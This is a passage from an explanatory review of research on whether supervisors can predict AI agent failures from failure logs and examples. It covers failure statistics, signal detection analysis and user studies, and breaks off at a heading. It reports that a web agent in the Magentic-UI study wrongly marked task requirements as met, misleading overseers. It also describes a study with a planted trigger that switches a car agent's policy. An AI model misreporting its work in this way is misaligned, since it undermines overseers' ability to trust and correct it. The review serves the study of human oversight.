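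Most agents lie somewhere in between. Let p be the chance of failure in a given state, and p̄ its average over all states. If runs from the same state are independent, and the supervisor sees a randomly chosen failure from the log, the chance that the agent fails again in that state is

p̄ + Var(p)/p̄,

where Var(p), the variance, measures how much p differs between states. This is as much as the bare fact of one failure can tell her, even with a perfect match. For the first robot, the variance is 0.16 and the formula gives 0.2 + 0.8 = 1; for the second, the variance is zero and the formula gives 0.2.

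Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, analysed one collection of real agent runs in which 17 models failed 58 per cent of their runs. About 70 per cent of the variance in outcomes was between different pairs of model and task, and the rest was between repeated runs of the same pair. As a rough estimate from these figures, a model that has failed a task once would fail it again about 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent after a success. At least in this collection, a past failure is therefore strong evidence that the model will fail the same task again. A failure on a similar task will usually be weaker evidence.

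Variation also makes it harder to find the right rule. Suppose the robot fails only half the time when its rule applies. A success then halves a rule's weight instead of eliminating it. After the failure and the two successes described above, "wet and heavy" and "all three" would together have a probability of 47 per cent, instead of being the only rules left.

Some of the apparent randomness in an agent's failures comes from conditions that nobody recorded. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote vague instructions to state what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the same figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent. Someone with a log of the instruction's wording and the screen's appearance could predict some of these failures, but no log can help them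 predict failures that depend on small numerical differences inside a server.

### A hard task or a bad run

Predicting which tasks an agent tends to fail is different from predicting which attempts at a given task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two repair tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent solved the first task in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.900 across the 20 runs. AUROC is the chance that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one, counting ties as half. Within either task, the predictor's AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because all ten attempts get the same score.

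The gap was just as wide in 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.5, which is chance, within a task. Predictors given the run's turns so far reached 0.54 within a task after five turns and 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, they were still at chance after twenty turns. In the collection of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

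A failure example that appears early in a run is therefore mostly evidence about the task. It can help the supervisor decide whether to give the agent the job, but it is a poor reason to interrupt the current attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same when they replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget. Choosing tasks by difficulty led to up to 3.5 times as many solved tasks as taking them in turn, but adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs brought no gain. They describe the early signal as weak rather than absent. A person watching a robot may also see something, such as a puddle, that has no equivalent in the text of a coding run.

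If the agent has never attempted a task, the supervisor has to rely on the task's resemblance to others. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted success on unseen repair tasks with an AUROC of 0.841, but their predictor also used the correct solution and the tests, which a supervisor wouldn't have. It reached 0.786 from the problem statement alone, and a predictor that used only each agent's overall success rate reached 0.718.

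Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, explain why that last figure is so high. In data from many agents, treating every task as equally hard still gave an AUROC of 0.715, because some agents are better than others. This doesn't help a supervisor with only one agent. They therefore measured how well predictions ranked tasks by difficulty within each of 17 benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation, was 0.399 with all their features and 0.225 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen. For one set of features, they converted a model's reasoning about the task into a list of numbers, as a program searching a log might. Used alone, these numbers gave a correlation of 0.107, little better than the length of the task text, and 0.017 on unseen benchmarks, which was worse than text length. Other ways of producing the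 numbers may work better, but two tasks with similar numbers are not necessarily equally hard for the agent.

### When the agent changes

A log describes the agent that produced it, and developers update agents often. In Ge and colleagues' model, the chance of success is σ(θ_m + θ_s − β), where θ_m is the ability of the language model, θ_s is the ability of the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions), β is the difficulty of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A new language model or scaffold therefore shifts the chance of success on every task. A hypothetical gain of 2 in ability would reduce a failure rate of 50 per cent to 12 per cent, and a failure rate of 90 per cent to 55 per cent. Failure rates estimated from the old log would then be too high for every task, although they would still rank the tasks in the right order.

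Real updates don't always preserve the order. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the success rates of two models on the same 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.863, so one model's record predicted the other's well. But in another setting, they gave a task-choosing program the records of Llama 3 agents that used a different scaffold, and it solved an average of 46.1 tasks within its budget, compared with 52.5 when it started with no records.

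An agent can also change while its language model stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues let an agent add lessons to its own written playbook over 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on a financial labelling benchmark peaked at 56.95 per cent after 150 steps and then fell to 6.85 per cent. The kind of failure also changed, with the share of responses that had no usable final answer rising from 17.6 to 71.8 per cent. Someone who read a log from step 150 would have had little warning of this. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents plans based on their earlier successes and failures. The plans made GPT-5 more reliable but lowered the share of tasks that Claude completed in all three attempts from 67.3 to 63.2 per cent. A log can become outdated even if nobody modifies the agent because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, the databases and tools around it change.

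Updates are especially damaging to a failure log because developers tend to repair the failures they know about. Suppose that, in the invented example, an update repairs 90 of the 120 failures that had a near failure in the log, and changes nothing else. The log still contains a near failure for 240 states, but the robot now fails in only 30 of them, or 12.5 per cent. It still fails in about 11 per cent of the states without a near failure, so the same examples now give the supervisor almost no help in predicting failures.

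Developers can prevent some of this by recording the agent's version with each failure and rerunning old failures after an update. One successful rerun isn't enough to justify removing a case from the log, because an agent that still fails half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing once. Its chance of passing five reruns in a row is only about 3 per cent.

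## How do researchers test whether users can anticipate failures?

Examples from an agent's failure log may not help people predict its failures, even when the log contains enough information to predict many of them. Researchers test whether an explanation helps by showing people cases whose outcomes are already recorded. They may ask people what the agent will do, whether it will fail, what would make it fail, or whether they would rather take over. A supervisor can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

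### What will the agent do?

In forward simulation, people predict what an AI system will do with a given input. The delivery robot's supervisor would look at a corridor and say whether the robot will drive on, slow down or turn back. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) also used a counterfactual version, in which people see an input, the system's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict the output for a slightly changed input. For example, the supervisor might learn how the robot handled an 80 cm door and predict what it would do at a 70 cm one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this version to compare explanations of language models.

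People can pass a poorly designed forward test without understanding the system. Some explanations give away the system's output, so Hase and Bansal tested people on different inputs from the ones explained. They also chose inputs so that the system was right on half and wrong on half, because otherwise a person could score well by working out the correct answer and assuming the system would give it too. They measured each person's accuracy after examples without explanations, and again after the same examples with explanations. People had to give an answer for every input.

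Under these rules, few explanations helped. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds on 32 students, who predicted how a model would classify film reviews or people's incomes. The kind closest to a failure example showed students the known case most similar to the input. It raised their accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 percentage points (p = 0.032) but made no significant difference in the forward test. This was the only significant result among the ten combinations of explanation and test, so it could be due to chance.

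Forward simulation also doesn't test whether users can predict the outcome of an agent's action, which matters most to a supervisor. She may correctly predict that the robot will drive into the wet corridor but not expect it to get stuck there. Gajcin and Dusparic's test of RACCER had the same limitation, because participants predicted an agent's next action but not its outcome.

### Will it fail?

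In failure prediction, researchers directly ask users whether an AI will succeed or fail. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, tested this with Vicki, a program that answers questions about photographs. Participants saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly. They didn't see Vicki's answer, because then they could have checked it instead of predicting.

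The 88 participants were right 59.88 per cent of the time. Always predicting success would have been right 61.52 per cent of the time, but would have missed every failure. When successes and failures count equally, participants scored 54.24 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always predicting success. These figures imply that participants predicted about 30 per cent of Vicki's failures and wrongly predicted failure for about 21 per cent of its successes. They were slightly better than chance at telling the two apart, but they predicted success too often.

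*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) also reports a second experiment, in which each participant saw 100 photographs with the same question, such as "Is it raining?". Some participants learned after each of the first 50 predictions whether Vicki had been right. On the other 50, without feedback, they were 13.09 percentage points more accurate than untrained participants, who were right 62.66 per cent of the time. Adding explanations made no significant difference, whether they were a chart of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers or either of two kinds of map showing which parts of the photograph influenced it. But only 14 people tested each explanation, two per question, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

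The feedback was in effect a long series of examples, so this is early evidence that past cases can teach people where a system fails. It is weak evidence that showing a single failure would help, because participants saw 50 cases, both successes and failures, and Vicki answered one question at a time rather than acting over many steps.

The way people study examples also matters, and scores during training can be misleading about which way works better. In a related task, participants had to predict Vicki's exact answer. Some trained on groups of 4 to 16 photographs for which Vicki had given the same answer, and they guessed that answer 68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 49.3 per cent for people who trained on single photographs. When everyone then predicted Vicki's answers for new single photographs, those who had trained on groups were correct 41.6 per cent of the time, compared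 with 51.1 per cent for those who had trained on single photographs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what the photographs had in common distracted people from the details of each one.

### What would make it fail?

A supervisor can predict a failure correctly for the wrong reason, which will mislead her when the next state differs. *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems* (Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with "Predict-Reason-Fix" questions. In one, participants pick the images in which a robot's camera system will miss a stop sign. They then choose the reasons from a list, such as poor lighting or a sign that faces away from the camera, and select the best remedy. Other questions concern a robot that locates itself with a laser and can confuse two similar corners. *Explainable AI for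 Robot Failures* also asks about causes and remedies, but only after the robot has failed.

Participants learned by causing failures themselves, either by exploring a tabletop model of a hospital in which an experimenter moved a small robot, or by moving a camera around a wet-floor sign until the system no longer recognised it. Balali and colleagues report that the training improved people's understanding of navigation failures. Participants already understood the camera system well before training, so they had little room to improve. The hands-on sessions worked better than a website with videos, though the experimenter's presence may explain part of the difference, since it could have made people pay more attention. A failure example on a supervisor's screen is more like the website than the hands-on sessions.

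The lists make the answers easy to score, but they also give hints. A supervisor who would not have thought of the laser may recognise it as the cause when she sees it listed. An open question avoids this, but someone then has to judge whether an answer such as "it got confused by the corridor" is correct. A person can also pick the riskiest images from a set without knowing how risky any of them is. The supervisor may know that wet floors cause trouble but not whether today's puddle justifies leaving her desk.

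### Would you take over?

In a takeover test, users make that decision and are penalized for mistakes, as in the assembly-line game with Marvin. This test comes closest to what a supervisor has to do, but its results are harder to interpret. Two supervisors may both think the robot has a 25 per cent chance of getting stuck, and only the more cautious one may step in. The difference in their decisions then doesn't show how well either understands the robot.

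When a supervisor takes over a real robot, researchers can't learn whether it would have failed. They can avoid this problem by using recorded runs, or a simulator in which the agent carries on alone. If they also ask the supervisor to estimate the chance of failure before each decision about whether to take over, they can tell whether a poor choice came from a bad prediction or from caution.

### A fair test of a failure example

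None of these experiments showed people a past failure from a state similar to the one they were judging. To test showing such failures as an explanation, researchers would first split the recorded runs into two sets, one for the failure log and one for the test states. All states from the same run have to go into the same set. Otherwise, the failure nearest to a test state might be the same incident a few seconds later, which would give away the answer.

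All groups should judge the same states, so that they face the same base rate of failure, and researchers should tell them that rate. Otherwise, people who see a failure may learn only that the robot fails more often than they thought. Making half of the test states failures, as Hase and Bansal did with errors, gives researchers more information about how many failures people catch. But it also makes failures more common than in most real work, where false alarms may be the bigger problem.

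Participants should not learn the outcome of a test state until they have answered, and preferably not until the whole test is over. Vicki's users learned a lot from feedback, and similar feedback could hide the effect of the examples. If the agent's behaviour varies between runs, researchers should also run it several times from each test state. If the robot gets stuck in five of ten runs from the same state, a wrong prediction about one of them is weak evidence of how well the supervisor understands the robot.

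To test whether a failure example works as a warning, researchers would display the nearest logged failure beside each test state. To test whether people learn about the robot from examples, they would let people study the examples first and then remove them before the test. In either case, they should randomly assign people to see examples or not, rather than test everyone both ways, because people who have seen the examples could still remember them when tested without them.

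The main group sees a failure from a similar state. The table shows what researchers can learn by comparing it with other groups.

| Other group sees | The comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole effect of the example, including the reminder that the robot can fail |
| A random failure from the log | The benefit of choosing a similar failure |
| A success from a similar state | The benefit of seeing the robot fail, as opposed to seeing it in a similar place |
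| The similar failure and a similar success | The benefit of adding a contrasting case |

Developers are most likely to leave out the group that sees a random failure, but without it they can't tell whether searching for a similar state helps. Researchers have used random controls to test other kinds of explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had people estimate ages from photographs with a model's help. Some participants saw explanations of an accurate model, some saw explanations of an inaccurate one, and some saw randomly generated explanations. None of these significantly changed people's accuracy or their trust in the model. If the explanations of the accurate model had helped, comparing them with the random ones would have shown whether their content was the reason.

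When researchers compare a failure example with a success example, they should pick a success about as close to the present state as the failure. Most agents succeed more often than they fail, so the nearest success will usually be closer than the nearest failure, and using it would test the effect of closeness as well. When researchers compare a single failure with a failure paired with a success, the pair also gives users an extra case. To find out whether the contrast or just the extra case helps, they would need another group that sees two similar failures.

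### Warier or more discerning?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that supervisors judge 40 states and the robot fails in 10 of them. A typical supervisor in each group gets these results.

| | Failures caught | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 4 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| With examples | 8 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 26 of 40 (65%) |

The examples doubled the number of failures caught but lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Accuracy is a poor measure here because someone who always predicts success scores 75 per cent.

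Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates how well people tell failures from successes from how readily they predict failure. It assumes that each state arouses some degree of suspicion in the supervisor. Her suspicion varies along one bell curve when the robot is going to succeed and along another, centred higher, when it is going to fail. She predicts failure whenever her suspicion exceeds some cut-off. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

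d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of failures the user correctly predicts, F is the share of successes for which she wrongly predicts failure, and z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. If the two curves have the same width, moving the cut-off changes H and F but not d′.

Without examples, d′ = z(0.4) − z(0.1) = −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03. With examples, d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.4) = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. The supervisor with examples is therefore hardly better at telling failures from successes. The examples mainly changed her response bias, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, which fell from 0.77 to −0.29. A positive c means reluctance to predict failure.

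Nearly all of the supervisor's improvement, from 4 failures caught to 8, comes from being more suspicious of everything. If a supervisor without examples simply lowered her cut-off until she also raised 12 false alarms, she would catch 7.8 failures on average at a sensitivity of 1.03. If the examples had made the first supervisor more discerning, she might have caught 8 failures with only 3 false alarms, giving her a d′ of 2.12 and an accuracy of 87.5 per cent.

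A warier supervisor can still earn more. At Marvin's rates (4 cents gained or 16 lost), a supervisor who takes over whenever she predicts failure would earn 27 × 4 − 6 × 16 = 12 cents without examples and 18 × 4 − 2 × 16 = 40 cents with them. But a notice telling her to be careful might have raised her earnings as much, without requiring a failure log. If showing people a random failure made them equally wary and earned them as much, the developer would have no reason to search for similar failures.

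Sensitivity is also hard to estimate from few failures. With only ten, one supervisor's d′ has a standard error of about 0.5, and catching one more or one fewer changes it a lot. Even with 100 supervisors in each group, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of about 0.07, roughly as large as the difference between 1.03 and 1.09. Researchers also can't calculate d′ for someone who catches every failure or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. If they ask for a chance of failure instead of a yes or no, they can calculate an AUROC for each person, which doesn't assume bell curves.

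The formula gives a low d′, about 0.27, for the untrained participants' predictions about Vicki. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses the theory in two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. The information they received before the task and the way the material was displayed both significantly affected how well they detected errors. But people in both works look for errors in existing outputs, so they don't have to anticipate failures.

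### Simulated users

A study with five groups and hundreds of people is expensive, so researchers want to rule out unhelpful explanations first. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, do this with simulated users called SimEvals. A simulated user is a machine-learning model that is given the information a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation. The researchers train the model on cases with known answers and test it on new ones. If it does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little useful information for that task.

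A developer could screen failure examples by training two simulated users to predict whether the robot fails, one given only the present state and the other also given the nearest logged failure. The amount of training matters because a simulated user trained on thousands of outcomes may learn the robot's weaknesses without the failure examples, whereas a new supervisor has seen no outcomes. Chen and colleagues therefore varied the number of training cases, in some tests from 4 to 1,000.

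The same explanations helped both the simulated users and people. One test repeated Hase and Bansal's forward simulation with LIME, a method that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. After 16 training cases, the simulated user was right 94.2 per cent of the time with LIME and 82.3 per cent without an explanation. Hase and Bansal's students had scored 81.9 per cent with LIME and 70.7 per cent without an explanation.

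In another test, simulated and human users predicted whether increasing one feature would increase a model's output. LIME helped both, but the simulated user reached 99.7 per cent accuracy and people only 69.4 per cent. With SHAP, another method of scoring features, the simulated user did slightly better than with no explanation (64.9 against 60.3 per cent), while people did slightly but not significantly worse (41.4 against 48.6 per cent). Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rely only on large differences between simulated users, and to use simulated users to plan human studies rather than replace them.

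In a third test, a simulated user had to detect whether a model's training data contained a systematic fault. It was right 63.2 per cent of the time with SHAP scores for one data point, 84 per cent with ten, and 100 per cent with a thousand. No human could have done well with only one data point, however clear the display, because it contained too little information. A single failure may also contain too little information for users to predict others.

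People also have difficulties that simulated users don't. In pilot studies described in an appendix to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, participants struggled once a case had three or more features. Many also misread the definition of a positive score as a rule for answering the questions, so the researchers shortened it. Simulations also don't test whether an explanation is true to the system, so an explanation that scores well in simulation could still mislead people. They may also underrate an explanation because simulated users lack knowledge that people have. A supervisor who sees a picture of a robot on a wet floor already knows that wheels slip on water, but a simulated user has to learn this from its training cases.

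Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already trained programs to predict Vicki's failures, and the results suggest that the explanations failed to help people for different reasons. A program given Vicki's confidence in its top five answers was right only 61.43 per cent of the time, hardly better than always predicting success (58.29 per cent). The confidence chart therefore contained little that could help anyone predict failures. A program that used one of the maps reached 73.14 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a similar program that used features of the whole photograph. This map seems to have contained useful information, but people who received feedback did no better when they also saw it. They may have been unable to read it, or they may already have learned the same things from the feedback.

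### Feeling sure

Hase and Bansal asked the students in their study to rate explanations and found no sign that the ratings predicted how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. Students gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of several explanations, which did not clearly improve their predictions. Asking supervisors whether an example helped them would be much easier than testing their predictions, but their answers may not show whether it did.

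Confidence can even rise without any gain in accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a system in which a language-model agent uses a web browser and the user can watch it, approve its actions or take over. In the first two studies, participants often missed the agent's errors. Some said they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked reasonable.

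For the third study, the researchers built a new display that listed the requirements of the task, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight finished answers, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Their accuracy rose only from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, or two more correct judgments out of 48.

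The two extra correct judgments came from participants accepting more correct answers rather than catching more errors. The published averages imply that they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, and accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either. But they were more confident when accepting wrong answers with the new display, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.64 with the old one.

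Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements misled participants, since the agent had wrongly reported some requirements as met. These participants were checking finished work rather than predicting failures, but a failure example could mislead users in a similar way. If the screen shows that the floor was wet when the robot got stuck and is dry today, the supervisor may feel sure that this delivery is safe, even if the heavy parcel caused the failure.

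## Do examples of an agent's behaviour help people find and predict its failures?

There seems to be no published experiment in which people see one failure from a state similar to the agent's current state and then predict whether the agent will fail. In a few experiments, people see a failure, but the designs make it impossible to tell whether seeing the failure improved anyone's predictions. In others, people see other kinds of behaviour. In most of those, they pick out a faulty agent or choose the better of two, which they can do without knowing where either agent will fail.

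### One failure, then a bet

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, came closest to testing a single failure. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants saw a photograph of the workspace and bet 2 dollars on either the robot or a fair coin, so betting on the robot made sense only if they thought it more likely than not to succeed. They also rated their confidence in the bet, and the researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

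The first video showed 145 people only a failure, such as the robot's arm pushing the bottle along because its gripper stayed shut. It showed the other 181 a success, in most cases just after a failure. When participants bet on the next attempt, the average score had fallen by 1.64 points among those who saw only a failure and risen by 1.12 points among the rest.

People do use a single failure when they judge the next attempt at the same task. But the robot succeeded in every later video, so losing confidence in it made people's predictions worse. The same loss of confidence would have improved their predictions if the robot had kept failing. The robot also had no policy for participants to learn about, because a person was controlling its arm remotely, which the researchers didn't tell them. Testing whether the failure made people better at telling which attempts would fail would have required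 a real agent with both failures and successes in the later attempts.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) includes a prediction test for teams of agents that each follow their own policy. In one part of the study, users saw a map on which the agents had failed to complete a task, with an explanation of which conditions they had not met. They then saw a second map and answered a question about what the agents would do there. Users answered more questions correctly with the paper's explanations than with a baseline that described each agent separately and left out how the agents depended on one another. The study compared two explanations of a failure, so it doesn't show what users would have learned from seeing the failure without a stated cause.

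Mittal and colleagues also presented failures one at a time, each on a card with a name, a definition and a short scenario. They asked how likely users would be to delegate similar tasks to an agent after such a failure. A user could answer "unlikely" without knowing which of those tasks the agent would get wrong.

### Spotting an agent that can't see its own ship

The best evidence on similar states comes from a 2021 experiment with Space Invaders, a video game in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, hides behind barriers and shoots at descending aliens. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues trained two agents to play it, a normal one and a faulty one that couldn't see its own ship because they had hidden that part of the screen. They had tried other faults, but these were too easy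 to notice. For example, an agent that couldn't see the bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. The agent that couldn't see its ship scored almost as well as the normal one, and people couldn't tell the two apart by watching them play.

The researchers recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. Each played the game for five minutes, watched a full game by each agent and guessed which agent was faulty. They then studied 20 screens, ten from each agent. Each screen appeared beside a similar one on which the agent would have acted differently, and a third picture highlighted the differences between the two. For each screen, participants marked which objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own answers and guessed again.

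For half of the participants, a program generated the similar screen. It started from z₀, a list of numbers that represents the present screen inside the agent's network, and searched for a nearby list z that made another action, a′, more likely. In simplified form, it minimised

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − P(a′ | z)).

The first term keeps z close to z₀, and the second falls as the agent becomes more likely to choose a′. Another network then drew a version of the screen to match the new z. The other half of the participants saw real screens instead. For each screen, the researchers searched 25 million recorded moments of play for the nearest one at which the agent had chosen a different action, measuring distance inside the agent's network. The table shows how many of the 30 people in each group gave each answer, and how many worked out what the faulty agent couldn't see.

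| Similar screens | Picked the faulty agent | Picked the normal agent | Couldn't tell | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated: before | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated: after | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Real: before | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Real: after | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The generated screens raised the share of people who found the faulty agent from 57 to 90 per cent. With real screens the share fell from 63 to 47 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Five of the 30 people in that group identified the fault, little better than the one in eight expected from guessing both the agent and the hidden object.

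One paragraph of the paper claims that both kinds of screen significantly helped, with p = 0.0009 for the real screens. This is inconsistent with the counts and with the paper's own discussion. The p-value seems to come from a test of whether the mix of the three answers had changed, which it had, mainly because five more people couldn't tell which agent was faulty.

In the generated screens, the faulty agent's ship never moved, which was the clue to its fault. The program changes the parts of a screen that influence the agent's choice, and an agent that can't see its ship doesn't respond to the ship's position. On the real screens, the ship had often moved because time had passed. Aliens had also appeared or vanished, and sometimes the game had restarted. These irrelevant differences hid the clue. The generated screens worked better even though people in a separate test rated them less realistic,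 with an average of 4.00 on a six-point scale compared with 4.97 for real screens.

A program that searches a failure log has the same difficulty as the group with real screens. It can only retrieve what has happened. Even 25 million recorded moments didn't always include a close match, and a failure log will be far smaller. Marking the differences between the old case and the present one may not fix this, because these participants had the differences highlighted and some still found them confusing. A supervisor who sees that the earlier door was narrower can discount the example. But if the door, floor, parcel, lighting and time of day all differ, she can't tell from a list of the differences which one matters.

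The successful group also needed several examples to see the pattern, and participants had ten screens for each agent. A ship that stays still on one altered screen is weak evidence, because a normal agent might also change its action when an alien disappears.

Participants in this experiment could identify the faulty agent without being able to predict its failures. The agent that couldn't see its ship scored almost as well as the other, so even someone who had worked out the fault would have learned little about when it was going to lose. Olson and colleagues considered asking participants to predict the agent's actions in new states, but decided against it partly because Anderson and colleagues had found that such predictions were difficult and sometimes worse than random guessing, since agents can succeed at these games in ways that people don't expect.

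### Picking the moments to show

If people need several examples, somebody has to choose them. An early method for doing so is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed to summarise an agent's behaviour in a few clips. It looks for states in which the choice of action matters a great deal. The importance of a state s is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all available actions. To use invented numbers, suppose the delivery robot is at a junction where turning left is worth 10 points and turning right 9. The importance is 1. At the top of a staircase, where turning back is worth 10 and driving on is worth −50, the importance is 60.

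The program runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five clips with the most important states. When it reaches a state more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaces that state's clip with a new one. Each clip has 40 states and continues for ten states after the important one, so that viewers see what led to the decision and what followed. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This prevents the summary from filling up with five nearly identical situations.

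Amir and Amir tested both versions with Ms. Pac-Man agents of varying skill. Participants saw summaries of different agents and chose one agent to play for them. They were significantly more likely to choose the better player with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips or the first clips the agent produced. The version that avoided similar clips helped them even more.

It is useful for a supervisor to be able to choose the better of two delivery robots, but they may still be unable to predict which of its trips will go wrong.

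HIGHLIGHTS can also miss failures because it relies on the agent's own estimates of what each action is worth. If the robot hasn't learned that wet floors are dangerous, it will give entering the wet corridor almost the same value as waiting for the floor to dry. The state will then seem unimportant, and the summary may leave it out, although the supervisor needs to see it. Critical states, another idea from 2018, have the same weakness. Olson and colleagues describe them as states in which one action is clearly better than all the others by the agent's own values. The two measures can disagree. If turning back at the staircase is worth 10, waiting 9.5 and driving on −50, the state is very important by the HIGHLIGHTS measure but not critical, because the robot has two good options.

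Later researchers gave users more control over what they saw. ASQ-IT, for example, lets users query an agent's behaviour on video. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants had to find the trigger that made a simulated car switch from normal driving to a second policy. They explored the agent's behaviour, proposed triggers, and tried to confirm or refute them. The study also used forty clips sorted by the importance HIGHLIGHTS assigned them.

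Someone who knows the trigger can predict when the car's behaviour will change, so finding a trigger is closer to predicting failures than choosing an agent is. A supervisor of a real agent has a harder job, because the car had one planted trigger with a consistent effect, while the delivery robot may get stuck on only half of its trips through the wet corridor, for reasons that also involve the parcel. The supervisor also has to suspect that a trigger exists before she can look for one.

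How people work through examples can also matter. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, studied an "after-action review" for AI, a structured process for assessing an agent's decisions, and found that it helped people locate an agent's faults. As with the faulty Space Invaders agent, people were asked to find what was wrong with the agent, not to predict its next failure.

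### Did the update make it worse?

When developers update an agent, users need to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people train an agent that moved around a small grid. The agent earned points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and each step. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and a program selected the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections. Participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

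One group saw the two policies on the board where they had just given corrections. A second group saw them on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call a salient contrast. A fourth group saw no demonstration and received every update automatically.

The salient contrasts helped participants most in judging which policy was better on average across 18 boards, especially when the update was harmful. Participants who saw salient contrasts correctly rejected harmful updates 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the familiar board. However, the familiar-board group was better at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. When it had, they were right 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the group with salient contrasts.

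The two results fit the idea that the most useful example depends on what the user wants to know. A supervisor who wants to know how a robot handles one door may learn most from seeing it at that door. If she wants to know how good the robot is in general, she may learn more from seeing it elsewhere in the building. The comparison is loose because participants who saw the familiar board watched what happened there and didn't have to predict it.

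The advantage of salient contrasts is also smaller than one comparison suggests. Solomon and colleagues report that the group with salient contrasts was more accurate than the fourth group, but members of the fourth group made no choices. Their score is just how often the updates helped, which was 65 per cent of the time across all boards. The informative comparisons are with the other two groups, whose members did make choices.

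A large contrast can also mislead users about whether an update is an improvement. Suppose an update earns half a point more on 17 boards and 6 points less on an 18th. It is slightly better on average, by (17 × 0.5 − 6)/18 ≈ 0.14 points, but the user would see only the board on which it does much worse. A dramatic failure can similarly mislead a supervisor.

Finding the board on which the policies' scores differ most also requires knowing those scores. In this experiment the scoring rule was fixed and known, so the program could have told participants which policy was better. Demonstrations make more sense when only the user can judge what she wants, but then the program would have to find the contrast without knowing how she would score it.

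At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. In the group with salient contrasts, people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than those who chose to play themselves. The other groups showed no significant difference. Yet the group with salient contrasts was no more satisfied with its demonstrations than the other groups were, and people who had seen the familiar board gave higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback. This is another sign that how much people like an explanation is a poor guide to how useful it is.

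### Which car would you take over?

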